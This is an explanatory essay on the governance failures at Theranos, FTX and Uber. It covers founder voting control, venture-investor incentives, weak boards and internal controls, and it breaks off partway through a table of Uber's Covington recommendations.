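# Governance failures at Theranos, FTX and Uber, and whether they recur at frontier AI companies

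## The three companies and how a startup is governed

Theranos, FTX and Uber were hypergrowth startups, young investor-funded companies whose sales, users or staff multiplied within a few years. Theranos sold blood tests. FTX ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and Uber, which is still in business, runs an app that matches passengers with drivers. At each company, a founder had so much power that hardly anyone could stop a bad decision, and few employees were responsible for spotting problems early. All three are now familiar cases of failed corporate governance, meaning the rules and habits that determine who runs a company, who can overrule them, and how anyone finds out what is happening inside it.

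The three companies failed in different ways, though. Juries convicted the leaders of Theranos and FTX of fraud, which means deceiving people to get their money or property. Uber broke laws and managed risk poorly. A company can run taxis without a licence and deceive no investor, and it can handle a danger badly without breaking any law. These differences affect which lessons apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them are also young, fast-growing and backed by private investors, but the weakness that lets a founder steal may not be the one that lets a company release a dangerous product.

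### What happened at each company

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was nineteen, to sell blood tests that needed only a few drops from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. According to the US securities regulator's announcement, the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, raised more than $700 million on false claims. They falsely claimed that the US military used the product in Afghanistan. They also claimed that revenue for 2014 would pass $100 million, but it was a little more than $100,000. Theranos's own analyzer could do only a small number of tests, and the company ran the vast majority of patients' samples on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Investors lost their money and some patients got unreliable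 results. The Wall Street Journal began to expose the company in October 2015, and it dissolved in 2018.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money and coins while they traded. Sam Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh founded it, and trading began in May 2019, according to Ray (2022), *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, the sworn statement of the executive who took over the bankrupt company. Bankman-Fried also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency for its owners' profit. FTX grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange before it collapsed in November 2022. An appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' funds on real estate, political contributions and investments while assuring them that their money was safe, according to Neumeister (2026), *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder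 Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The judge who sentenced him put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and refused to give him credit for the possibility that some of them would recover some money.

Uber's case is messier than the other two, and no court has convicted the company of fraud. Garrett Camp and Travis Kalanick founded it in 2009, and by 2017 it operated in hundreds of cities and investors had valued it at close to $70 billion. It often opened in a city without the licences that taxi firms needed, and its staff used a software tool called Greyball to hide cars from officials who were trying to catch its drivers. Hackers took the data of 57 million riders and drivers in 2016, and Uber kept quiet about it for a year. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment that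 the personnel department had brushed aside. Kalanick resigned as chief executive that June under pressure from large investors. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The company continued without Kalanick and sold shares to the public in 2019.

### Where the criminal cases stand

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials in San Jose, California. A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 on four counts of defrauding investors, and Judge Edward Davila sentenced her that November to eleven and a quarter years in prison. Balwani received nearly thirteen years. In 2025 an appeals court upheld both convictions, both sentences and an order to repay $452 million, according to ABC News' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*.

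On March 26, 2026, Davila cut a year from Holmes's prison term under a newer rule for first-time offenders in some non-violent cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term* (2026). Her lawyers had asked for a cut of up to 27 months, as Hurtado and Blumberg note. Her request for a commutation, a presidential order to shorten the sentence, was still pending in January 2026. By September, she was due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026). Balwani has no ordinary appeals left. The Supreme Court's docket for *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) listed his petition for the justices' conference of September 28, 2026, and the court declined to hear it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction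 Challenge*.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years. A judge refused him a new trial in April 2026, and the appeals court rejected his appeal on June 12, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). That same week, Grinstein's *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (2026) reported that his name had appeared in the Justice Department's database of pardon applicants. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* summarises the petition, in which he calls the forfeiture a "crushing fine".

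In 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a felony, both in connection with the 2016 data theft. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he took money from anyone. He got probation. An appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists his petition for June 25, 2026.

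### Who holds power in a venture-backed company

At the start the founders own all the shares and answer to nobody. They then raise venture capital (VC), money that funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. The funds expect a few very large wins to pay for many losses. In each investment, called a "round", the company creates and sells new shares, so the cash goes into the business and existing shareholders own a smaller percentage. Lawyers track who owns which shares in a list called the cap table.

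The board of directors stands between the shareholders and the managers. It appoints and removes the chief executive and must oversee the company, while the executives take the daily decisions. Investors usually bargain for board seats when they put money in, and later boards often add independent directors, who are neither executives nor tied to a founder or major investor. Here is an invented but fairly ordinary case with two founders, in which every round brings in investors who end up with a fifth of the enlarged company (it leaves out shares for employees, which would shrink the founders' part further):

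| Stage | Founders' shares | Board seats: founders | Board seats: investors | Board seats: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 80% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 64% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 51% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After round 4 | 41% | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the textbook case, with one vote per share, these founders lose their majority on the board in the third round and their majority among shareholders in the fourth. From the third round on, the other directors can dismiss a founder who is chief executive if they all agree. Founders with enough bargaining power can avoid this, for example by keeping super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each, as Holmes did until her settlement with the SEC in 2018.

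Investors also protect themselves by contract. They commonly get a veto over a few large decisions, such as a sale of the company, and a liquidation preference, which is a right to be paid first if the company is sold or closes. At Theranos this right was worth a lot on paper. The SEC explained that, under the settlement, Holmes would get nothing for her shares in a sale or closure until investors had received more than $750 million. But investors with this right still get nothing if no money is left, and the right doesn't let them see what is happening in the laboratory.

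In a startup, the roles of owner, director and manager overlap. A founder may be the chief executive, a director and the largest shareholder at once. A venture capitalist on the board owes a duty to the company but also has a fund to look after. Pollman (2019), in *Startup Governance*, argues that the usual theories of corporate governance fit startups badly for this reason. Those theories describe public companies, where scattered shareholders try to control hired managers. A startup has several kinds of shareholder with overlapping roles, and their interests conflict with each other's as well as with the managers'. An early investor, for example, might be happy with a sale price that wipes out the gains of employees who joined last year. Pollman finds that these conflicts tend to multiply as the company matures and more people acquire a claim on it, so governance gets harder at about the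 time when the sums become large.

Spreading shares among many investors can also weaken oversight. About 600 outside investors shared roughly a quarter of the company behind FTX's main exchange, and Ray knew of no investor other than the co-founders who held more than 2%. An investor with so small a stake has little reason to spend months checking the books and little leverage if the founder says no.

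Private companies also get less outside scrutiny. They do not have to publish the regular financial reports that US law requires of public companies, and their shares seldom trade, so nobody bets professionally that the price is too high. The law against deceiving investors still applies to them, as Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement at the SEC, emphasized when he announced the Theranos charges.

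### Checks inside the company: the three lines model

No board can look at every payment or test result, so companies rely on internal controls, which are routine checks that prevent or reveal errors and abuse. Examples include requiring a second signature and a monthly reconciliation of the company's ledger against the bank's statement. The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, divides this work among three groups. Managers are responsible for the risks their activities create. A risk function challenges those managers. Its staff find, measure and report risks, and do not build or sell the product. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board.

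Suppose a marketing manager wants to pay an advertising agency $50,000. She files a request. Someone in the finance department who does not work for her looks up the contract, confirms that the agency did the job and releases the money. Some months later an internal auditor pulls that payment out along with forty others and asks whether the agency exists, whether the person in finance really looked, and whether anyone has been splitting big bills to stay under the limit for approval. To steal the $50,000 the manager would need a fake agency and a careless or dishonest colleague, and then some luck with the auditor. (Strictly, many firms would count the approval itself as part of the managers' own line, and would keep the second line for the people who set the limits and watch for breaches. Either way, the person who wants the money does not get to judge the request.)

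The same division of duties works for a blood test or a trial run of a self-driving car. Someone produces the result, someone with no stake in the launch date reviews it, and someone else later checks whether the review was real.

A firm of ten people cannot staff all this and probably does not need to, since the founder sees every bill. At a thousand employees the founder no longer can, and nobody will unless the company has deliberately built a system to do it. One of Ray's first aims at FTX was to put in place audit, cash-management and risk-management systems that had been missing or inadequate. The model is also weak at the top. If one person can both order the finance department to pay and dismiss the auditor, the company has only one line, whatever its organisation chart shows. Only a board that is willing to act on the auditor's report can correct that.

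### What trials, bankruptcy filings and commissioned reviews can show

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from people who investigated them for their own purposes, which affected what they looked for.

Criminal trials give the firmest evidence, but only on narrow questions. Witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined, and the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, Judge Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the stand, and the colleagues who testified against him had pleaded guilty and could hope for lighter sentences. A jury also decides only the charges in front of it and gives no reasons. Holmes's jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, while Balwani's jury, which heard much the same case, convicted him on every count, including those involving patients. Holmes's acquittal means that the jurors were not sure she was guilty of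 that crime, not that the blood tests worked. And because a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant intended, a trial may barely address why the directors asked so little.

A regulator's complaint is weaker evidence than a verdict, because it is one side's case. The SEC's figure for Theranos's 2014 revenue comes from a complaint that Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

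Bankruptcy filings cover much more. Ray, who had earlier helped wind up the energy company Enron, had access to FTX's files and staff and wrote under penalty of perjury. He reproduces a balance sheet showing $13.46 billion of assets at Alameda but says he has no confidence in it, because it was unaudited and was produced while Bankman-Fried was in charge. But he filed the declaration six days after he took over, and his stated aims included recovering property and investigating claims against the founders. The creditors he worked for stood to gain if those claims succeeded, which gave him a reason to portray the old management harshly. A jury later examined the missing customer money, and his account of it has held up. His statement that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" is a professional opinion that no jury had to rule on. A bankruptcy examiner, an independent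 person who investigates the company and reports publicly, has less stake in the findings. FTX's case got one only in 2024, after an appeals court required it.

A company can also pay for a review of itself. Lawyers hired by the board can interview staff freely and ask why something happened, whether or not it was a crime. But the client sets the scope and decides what to release. In 2017 Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with former US attorney general Eric Holder, to examine its workplace. Uber published the recommendations but kept the underlying findings private. One recommendation was to give some of Kalanick's duties to other people. Readers can infer that the lawyers thought he was responsible for too much, but cannot tell which incidents led them to that view.

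## How founders gained control that investors could not override

Shareholders elect the directors, so founders who control enough votes choose the people who are supposed to supervise them. The simplest way to control the votes is to own more than half of the shares. Each funding round makes a majority harder to keep, so founders with bargaining power also ask for other protections, usually shares with extra votes or a contract that lets them name directors. Founders also have more control when the other shareholders are numerous and small. Holmes relied on extra votes and Bankman-Fried on the size of his stake. Kalanick had less of both, and his power came mostly from board seats.

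### How a minority owner can outvote everyone else

Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 40 million shares with one vote each. She owns 20% of the company but casts 100 million of the 140 million votes, about 71%, so she can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

She can also keep raising money for a long time before she loses her majority of the votes. The company would have to sell another 60 million one-vote shares before the other shareholders matched her 100 million votes, and by then she would own only 9% of the company. In general, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each, while all other shares carry one, has a majority as long as she owns more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the company. That threshold is one eleventh with ten votes per share and a little under 1% with a hundred. Lawyers call this share arrangement a dual-class structure,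 and it ends when the founder converts her shares into ordinary one-vote shares.

A founder can get board seats by contract. The main shareholders sign a voting agreement, promising to vote for each other's chosen directors, and the founder bargains for as many seats as possible. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) explains why these seats matter more than the vetoes that investors usually negotiate. A veto lets an investor block a sale of the company, but only the board can start one or dismiss the chief executive. The paper cites earlier research on startup sales, which found that founders and employees were more likely to be paid some money ahead of the investors' liquidation preference when the investors did not control the board. Presumably the investors gave up that money to get the board votes they needed for the sale.

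Small shareholders have little reason to check a company's books and even less to organize opposition to its founder. An organizer has to find allies, pay lawyers and risk a reputation for turning on founders, so a founder may keep control with less than half of the votes.

### Theranos and FTX

Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each, according to *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023), which gave her a majority of the votes and the power to replace any director who opposed her. She gave up this control only in March 2018, when she agreed to convert her super-voting shares into ordinary ones as part of a settlement with the SEC. She also returned 18.9 million shares, paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. By then, more than two years had passed since the Wall Street Journal's first article questioning Theranos's blood tests,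 and the company had only months left. Throughout that time, the other shareholders could not have outvoted her.

Bankman-Fried didn't need extra votes. He owned most of the shares in each of the four groups of companies that Ray found when he took over:

| Main company in the group | Business | Bankman-Fried's share | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Realm Shires | FTX's US exchange and related firms | about 53% | about 570, with 22% between them |
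| FTX Trading | the main international exchange | about 75% | about 600, with 25% between them |
| Alameda Research | hedge fund | about 90% | none |
| Clifton Bay Investments | private investments | about 67% | none |

The outside investors could not have outvoted Bankman-Fried even by acting together, and as far as Ray knew, none of them held more than 2% of any group. The gaps in the last column are, if anything, more important. FTX lent its customers' deposits to Alameda (Eldar, 2023, *Dual-Class IPOs*), and no outside investor held shares in Alameda. The funds that had invested in the exchange therefore had no shareholder rights in the company that was spending its customers' money.

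Malenko writes in *Board Dynamics Over Startup Life Cycle* that FTX raised billions of dollars while its founder was the only director, but Eldar writes that it had no board at all. The difference hardly mattered to investors, because in either case no outsider could force a vote at a board meeting.

### Uber and the three extra seats

Kalanick's position was much weaker on paper. In the summer of 2017 he held about 10% of Uber's stock and 16% of its votes, according to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), the document with which one of Uber's early investors sued him. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had more than he did, with 13% of the stock and 20% of the votes. (Aran and Pollman write that Kalanick held most of the voting power. That doesn't fit these figures, unless they are counting his allies' votes along with his own.)

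What he did have was a growing hold over the board. In May 2016 an Uber officer asked the directors and several large investors to approve a batch of amendments to the company's rules. One of them created three new seats, all for Kalanick to fill:

| Who chose the director | Seats before June 2016 | Seats afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| TPG, an investment firm | 1 | 1 |
| Expa-1, which chose co-founder Garrett Camp | 1 | 1 |
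| Seat reserved for the chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Holders of a majority of Class B shares | 4 | 4 |
| Kalanick | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Benchmark and TPG now chose two of the eleven directors. Kalanick controlled four seats, his own as chief executive and the three new ones, and he would keep control of the new ones even if he lost his job. He also held about 35% of the Class B shares. With allies who owned roughly another 15%, he could fill the four seats that Class B shareholders elected, which would give him control of eight.

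Benchmark agreed to the amendment, and its partner Bill Gurley approved it as an Uber director. Benchmark believed that the amendment would have failed without its votes. It later alleged that Kalanick had tricked it by withholding information about Otto, a self-driving startup that Uber was buying for an estimated $680 million. That April, Uber's own investigators had reported interim findings on whether Otto's people had taken files from Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, and Benchmark said that Kalanick knew of these findings and did not disclose them. No court ever ruled on the allegation. But even by its own account, Benchmark could have stopped Kalanick from gaining more control and chose not to, at a time when it thought he was doing well.

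Benchmark changed its mind a year later. In June 2017 Gurley and four other large shareholders signed a letter asking Kalanick to resign, Fortune (2017) reported. They cited Waymo's lawsuit over the files and the Greyball software. Aran and Pollman put the group's share of the votes at 40%, which was not a majority, so they could ask him to leave but not force him out. Kalanick resigned as chief executive on June 20 and gave up the board seat that went with the job, then appointed himself to one of the three seats he had gained the year before.

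Benchmark sued in Delaware on August 10. It asked the court to cancel the three seats and accused Kalanick of fraud and of planning a return as chief executive. It also said he had promised in writing to let other directors approve his choices for the two remaining seats, but then refused to sign an agreement requiring this. Kalanick denied wrongdoing and argued that the dispute belonged in private arbitration. He called the suit part of a larger scheme to oust him and take away power that was rightfully his, according to Lincoln Daily News. His lawyers pointed out that Benchmark's $12 million investment had grown to more than $7 billion under his leadership, Fortune (2017) reported.

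Many of Uber's other shareholders criticised Benchmark for suing Kalanick. Benchmark and Kalanick settled as part of a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank, which bought a large stake in Uber, including nearly a third of Kalanick's shares. Uber also enlarged its board and changed its voting rules under the deal. Kalanick remained a director until December 2019. Uber's investors did eventually override him, but it took a private campaign, a lawsuit and a new shareholder with billions to spend.

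### Why investors agreed to these terms

Benchmark's signature in 2016 was not unusual for its time. Ewens and Malenko reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. Among startups that got their first venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round. Among those that started in 2013, they controlled about 25%. Founder control almost doubled over the same period. On the remaining boards neither side had a majority, and independent directors held the deciding votes. Investors did usually take over eventually: across the whole sample they controlled 62% of boards by the fourth round. (California companies are under-represented, because those that raised money only within the state could avoid the federal filing on which the data depend. Theranos and Uber were both Californian.)

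Founders most likely gained this control because they needed any one investor less and could therefore bargain for better terms. Ewens and Malenko tested this using an event unrelated to governance, Amazon's decision to begin renting out computing power in 2006. Startups in some industries no longer had to buy their own servers, so they needed less money early on, and investor control of boards fell in those industries compared with the others. This is good evidence about small young companies but weaker evidence about a company like Uber, which needed enormous sums. Companies like Uber, however, had more investors to choose from, so a founder who disliked one fund's terms could find another. Eldar notes that venture funding more than tripled between 2010 and 2019, as hedge funds, mutual funds and foreign governments' investment funds joined in. A 2012 US law also let companies stay private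 with up to 2,000 shareholders, up from 500.

Funds responded by advertising how little they would interfere. Felicis Ventures, for example, announced that it would give up its right to vote against the founders it backed (Griffith, 2017, *The Era of 'Founder-Friendly' Startup Investing Is Over*).

In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) doubt that competition fully explains why funds gave up supervision. If supervision by investors makes a company more valuable, founders ought to accept it in return for a better price for their shares. Broughman and Wansley argue that funds gave it up because they wanted founders to be willing to take big risks. A fund's returns depend on a few very large wins, so it cares far more about the chance of another one than about avoiding failures.

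An invented example shows how founders and investors can disagree about risk. A founder and a fund each own 20% of a company. The founder can follow a cautious plan that will certainly make the company worth $100 million, or a reckless one with a 5% chance of making it worth $4 billion and a 95% chance of leaving it worthless. The reckless plan is worth $200 million on average, twice as much as the cautious one. If the fund owns the same stake in forty such companies, all follow the reckless plan, and their results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, so the fund will want every founder to be reckless. The founder has only one company, so she would be giving up a certain $20 million for a 5% chance of $800 million, and most people would refuse.

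Broughman and Wansley describe an unwritten bargain in which a founder agrees to gamble and the fund reduces her personal risk. The fund lets her sell some shares early, leaves her in charge when things go badly, and helps her find a dignified exit if the company fails. They argue that the liquidation preference, which entitles investors to be paid first when the company is sold, also makes the founder more willing to take risks. If investors must get $50 million back first, she gets nothing from a sale at $50 million, so she loses little by betting everything on a much bigger result. Scholars had mostly treated the preference as a test of confidence, since only a founder who expects to do well would agree to it.

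The theory that funds and founders have an unwritten bargain is attractive but hard to prove. There is no document to examine, and much of the evidence, such as funds' reluctance to criticise founders in public, would look the same if funds were simply desperate to win the next deal. The theory also fits Uber better than Theranos or FTX. Uber opened a taxi service without licences in the hope that passengers would like it enough to change the law, and a fund that had made such a bargain might welcome that bet. But no fund gains when a founder invents revenue or spends customers' deposits, so for Theranos and FTX the theory can at most explain why investors weren't watching. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge this drawback. In their model, a fund with a reputation for being friendly to founders gets into companies on better terms but then suffers more from bad management that it failed to notice.

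Other people suffer too, without having agreed to the risk. Employees paid partly in shares depend on one company, as the founder does, but get none of the founder's protections, and the public may be harmed if a product is dangerous. The professors quoted in Luce (2024), *Why have venture capitalists become so founder-friendly?*, doubt that any "simple policy intervention" could keep the benefits and remove the excesses.

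### The case for founder control

Investors may also have thought that founders would run the companies better. A founder often knows things about a product that she can't easily convey to a board, and she may be unwilling to put years of work into a company if investors can dismiss her just before it pays off. Ewens and Malenko, who review the economic theory behind both arguments, note that they are strongest when a company is young, because a company depends less on its founder's knowledge and effort as it grows. By that reasoning, a founder's control should shrink as the company grows, but Kalanick's increased when Uber was already one of the largest private companies in the world.

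Apple pushed out its co-founder Steve Jobs, later brought him back, and then had its most successful years. Google's founders sold shares to the public in 2004 under a dual-class structure and warned buyers that the company would fund ambitious projects that might fail. These stories influenced many founders and investors, but a few successes aren't enough to tell whether founder control helps on average.

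Broader studies of public companies have mixed results. Early ones found that companies were worth less when insiders' votes far exceeded their ownership. Eldar, who defends dual-class structures, objects that many of those companies were old media businesses, and that weak companies may have adopted the structure to avoid a takeover. More recent results are more favorable to founders. A group of dual-class companies, most of them newer technology firms, beat the market between 2009 and 2019. Another study found that dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar companies but fall behind them later, which would fit the idea that a founder's special contribution fades. Broughman and Wansley, however, cite evidence that startups do better after venture capitalists replace a founder. Whether founder control is associated with fraud is a separate question.

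Eldar mainly argues that founders value control so highly that many would keep their companies private, where few outsiders see the accounts, if selling shares to the public meant giving it up. He thinks it is better to let them keep their votes and make them publish their finances. His best example is the office-rental company WeWork. Its founder, Adam Neumann, had majority control and a supportive board, but when WeWork tried to list its shares in 2019, investors read the details and judged the price absurd, and the listing collapsed. The argument's weakness is that listing is voluntary. Holmes and Bankman-Fried could also have sought a dual-class listing, but neither company ever went public.

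### Founders who left in spite of their control

Neumann stepped down in September 2019, soon after the failed listing, although nobody had the votes to remove him. Aran and Pollman collect such cases and argue that legal control protects a founder less than most scholars assume. WeWork was running out of cash, and Neumann had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars against his shares, so a further fall in their value could have ruined him. In October, SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, agreed to rescue the company, buy most of his shares and lend him $500 million to repay his debts. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, which sold software for managing staff and health insurance. He still resigned in 2016, after admitting that he had written a program that helped employees get around the licensing rules for insurance brokers.

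In these cases the founder could have stayed but left because staying had become too difficult. A startup that spends more than it earns needs new money every year or two, so an investor can do more damage by refusing to provide it, or to recommend the company to others, than by voting against the founder. Regulators may also be close to acting, and staff may be leaving. Personal troubles matter too. Kalanick's mother had died in a boating accident shortly before his investors asked him to go.

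Aran and Pollman acknowledge that they don't know how often this happens. They looked for founders who left, so the number who stayed can't be estimated from their examples. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, stayed in charge of Meta, Facebook's owner, while its shares lost more than half their value. He has said that he would have been fired several times without voting control.

Such pressure also works only when people know that something is wrong, a limit that matters more for Theranos and FTX. Newspapers had reported Uber's troubles for months before Gurley's group wrote its letter. Holmes and Bankman-Fried were hiding theirs, and Bankman-Fried could also draw on customers' deposits, so he depended less on his investors' goodwill. By the time outsiders knew enough to want him gone, little of the company was left to save. Ray agreed to run FTX in the early hours of November 11, 2022, and his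 first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filing.

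## Why the boards did not catch the problems

Many directors never learned that anything was wrong. Outside directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and mostly see what the chief executive shows them. This lack of information was a separate problem from voting control, which made founders hard to remove.

Directors need four things to oversee a risk. Some of them must understand the subject well enough to recognize a bad answer even when it sounds convincing. They need information that doesn't pass only through the chief executive, for instance from an auditor or the head of a laboratory. They need time to read it and follow it up. And they need the power to act on what they find, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. A board can sometimes make up for something it lacks, as when directors who know no chemistry hire a chemist. But that won't help much if the chemist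 reports to the person whose claims are in doubt.

### Theranos before and after the famous directors

Theranos had two quite different boards. The early one was small and included Avie Tevanian, a former software chief at Apple. *Theranos* (Neto, 2020), a case study of the company, reports that he joined in 2006 and invested $1.5 million. Tevanian noticed that the revenue forecasts kept rising although the deals behind them never seemed to materialise. Products were late, and Holmes had just fired the finance chief. When Tevanian asked to see the contracts, she told him that lawyers were reviewing them.

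Tevanian had also watched Holmes demonstrate the device. She would prick her finger, put the blood in the machine and then sometimes explain that a part had stopped working. Tevanian expected some of this from an unfinished product, but "it never got any better", he told Dunn, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*. In late 2007 he opposed a plan to issue special stock to a foundation that Holmes had created, because he thought it would give her more votes. The board's chairman, the venture capitalist Donald Lucas, then suggested that Tevanian resign because Holmes felt he was asking too many questions, and he resigned.

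A few months later, probably in 2008, the company's general counsel, Michael Esquivel, brought the board evidence that Holmes had exaggerated her forecasts. The directors decided to replace her with a more experienced executive. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed the company, told an audience at Stanford GSB (2018) that she talked her way out of it. She promised to be more open and then fired Esquivel, Neto writes. The board briefly had both the information and the power it needed to remove her, but it let her stay and lost the employee who had told it the truth.

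George Shultz, a former secretary of state, joined the second, more famous board in 2011 and persuaded other well-known people to follow. By 2014 the board had grown from five directors to twelve. Over these years its members included Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state; William Perry, a former defense secretary; the former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist; the retired admiral Gary Roughead; and James Mattis, a retired general who later became defense secretary. Holmes and Balwani, who were a couple, also had seats. According to Neto, they hid their relationship from the other directors.

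Fortune's *Theranos’ board* (2015) pointed out that none of the directors had formal expertise in accounting, auditing or law. Theranos replied that the board included a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and a nationally recognised physician, and that the company had a separate medical advisory board. So some directors did know medicine, despite the common complaint that none did. But a career in public health doesn't necessarily teach the specialised skill of checking whether a new analyzer gives reliable results. The lack of an accountant may have mattered just as much, because an accountant would probably have asked for the contracts that Tevanian never got to see.

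Mattis's testimony at Holmes's trial gives the clearest picture of what directors knew. *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes* (Ordonez, 2021) reports that he said Holmes ran board meetings and was his only source of information about the devices. MassDevice reported that when he visited the headquarters in 2013, he saw the Theranos analyzer but none of the commercial machines that did most of the testing. When he asked Holmes why she wanted him, since he had no medical background, she said he could help build elite teams. The company paid him $150,000 a year and gave him 500,000 stock options, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*, so he stood to gain if the share price rose.

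While he was still in the military, Mattis wanted to test the Theranos device properly, by running it alongside the machines the Navy already used and comparing the results. He told the jury that he wanted this data before he risked his reputation, according to KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*. The comparison never happened, and he joined the board anyway.

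Other directors were less curious. Shultz and Roughead testified in 2017 in an investor's lawsuit (Bloomberg, 2017). Shultz said he had assumed that Theranos used its own technology and had not looked into it: "It didn't occur to me." Roughead said he knew that the company sometimes used other firms' machines, but learned how often only from the press, and even then did not ask Holmes about it directly. Shultz had also been given a hint. His grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, testified that when Shultz went for a test, staff put a needle in his arm and made an excuse for not using the finger prick, which was the company's selling point.

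Theranos still had not commissioned an outside investigation of the allegations by March 20, 2017, seventeen months after the Journal's first article (Axios, 2017). The directors had relied on Holmes for their knowledge of the technology. At her trial, Holmes deflected responsibility by pointing to the expertise of the directors and the laboratory staff (Michigan Public, 2021).

Even with better information, the later board could not have outvoted Holmes, who eventually held 99% of the votes, according to Carreyrou. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Theranos restructures board amid questions about its technology* that the company restructured its board two weeks after the Journal's article. Shultz and Roughead left the board that year.

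### FTX companies that never held a board meeting

FTX hardly had a board, and its main exchange had no independent director to question Bankman-Fried. Ray found that many companies in the group, especially those in Antigua and the Bahamas, lacked appropriate governance, and he understood that many had never held a board meeting.

Ray's remedy helps show what was missing at FTX. He appointed five independent directors and divided them among the four groups of companies. The international exchange got two, including a former chief judge of Delaware's federal trial court. Ray expected the companies to have many claims against one another, so the directors were to set up procedures for handling conflicts of interest between the groups.

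These conflicts existed long before the bankruptcy. When the exchange lent customers' deposits to Alameda, it had an interest in getting collateral and a repayment date, while Alameda was better off without either. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, so nobody negotiated for the exchange. Alameda had also lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried himself and $543 million to his co-founder Singh. At an ordinary company, directors who had nothing to gain from such loans would have had to consider them. One independent director with access to the accounts could at least have asked what would happen if the borrowers couldn't pay.

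### Uber's directors and their other interests

Uber had a working board, and some of its directors were among the most experienced investors in the industry. Before June 2016, they also had a good deal of power. But the board had no reliable way of learning what Kalanick didn't tell it, and some directors had reasons not to press him.

In its lawsuit, Benchmark complained as an investor that Kalanick had hidden his mismanagement from it. Pollman points out that this is odd, because Benchmark also had a director on Uber's board, who shared responsibility for setting up systems to bring such misconduct to light.

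She offers two explanations for this kind of weak supervision. A young startup's board mostly helps to build the business and spends little on controls, which is sensible when nobody knows yet whether the product will sell. The directors then keep these habits as the company grows, because everyone on the board needs the next valuation to be higher than the last. Research she cites found that companies on their way to a stock market listing became serious about governance, on average, only six years after they were founded.

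Her other explanation is that directors from venture funds need the founder's goodwill to get into later rounds and other deals. Benchmark's Bill Gurley has likewise said that good venture capitalists used to storm into boardrooms and demand answers, but that an investor with that reputation now won't win the next deal.

Some directors also have too little time. Pollman cites a count of 24 venture capitalists who each sat on the boards of nine or more technology startups, including one who sat on eighteen. If each board meets six times a year, and each meeting takes a day to prepare for and a day to attend, eighteen boards take 216 days. That is most of a working year and leaves little time for visiting a laboratory or finding new investments.

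A 2017 survey of thirty prominent private technology companies found that only about half had any independent directors, who would seem the obvious people to catch problems. SpaceX, Stripe and Reddit had none. Startups that do have independent directors often use them to break ties between founders and investors, and may choose friends of one side or the other. Pollman says nobody knows how common failures of oversight are, because the public hears only about those that end in a leak or a lawsuit.

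### The Covington recommendations

Uber's board did eventually investigate. On February 20, 2017, the day after Susan Fowler published her account of harassment, the company hired Eric Holder and Tammy Albarrán of Covington & Burling. The directors set up a special committee to oversee the work. Covington's team interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, searched databases containing over three million documents, and had a consulting firm run anonymous online focus groups.

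The board unanimously adopted every recommendation, and on June 13 the company released the thirteen-page list with Uber's *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017), while the full report stayed private. Covington didn't sort its proposals by what a board needs, but many of them fit the four needs well:

| What a board needs | What Covington proposed |
|---|---|
| Expertise | More independent directors, with meaningful experience on other boards |
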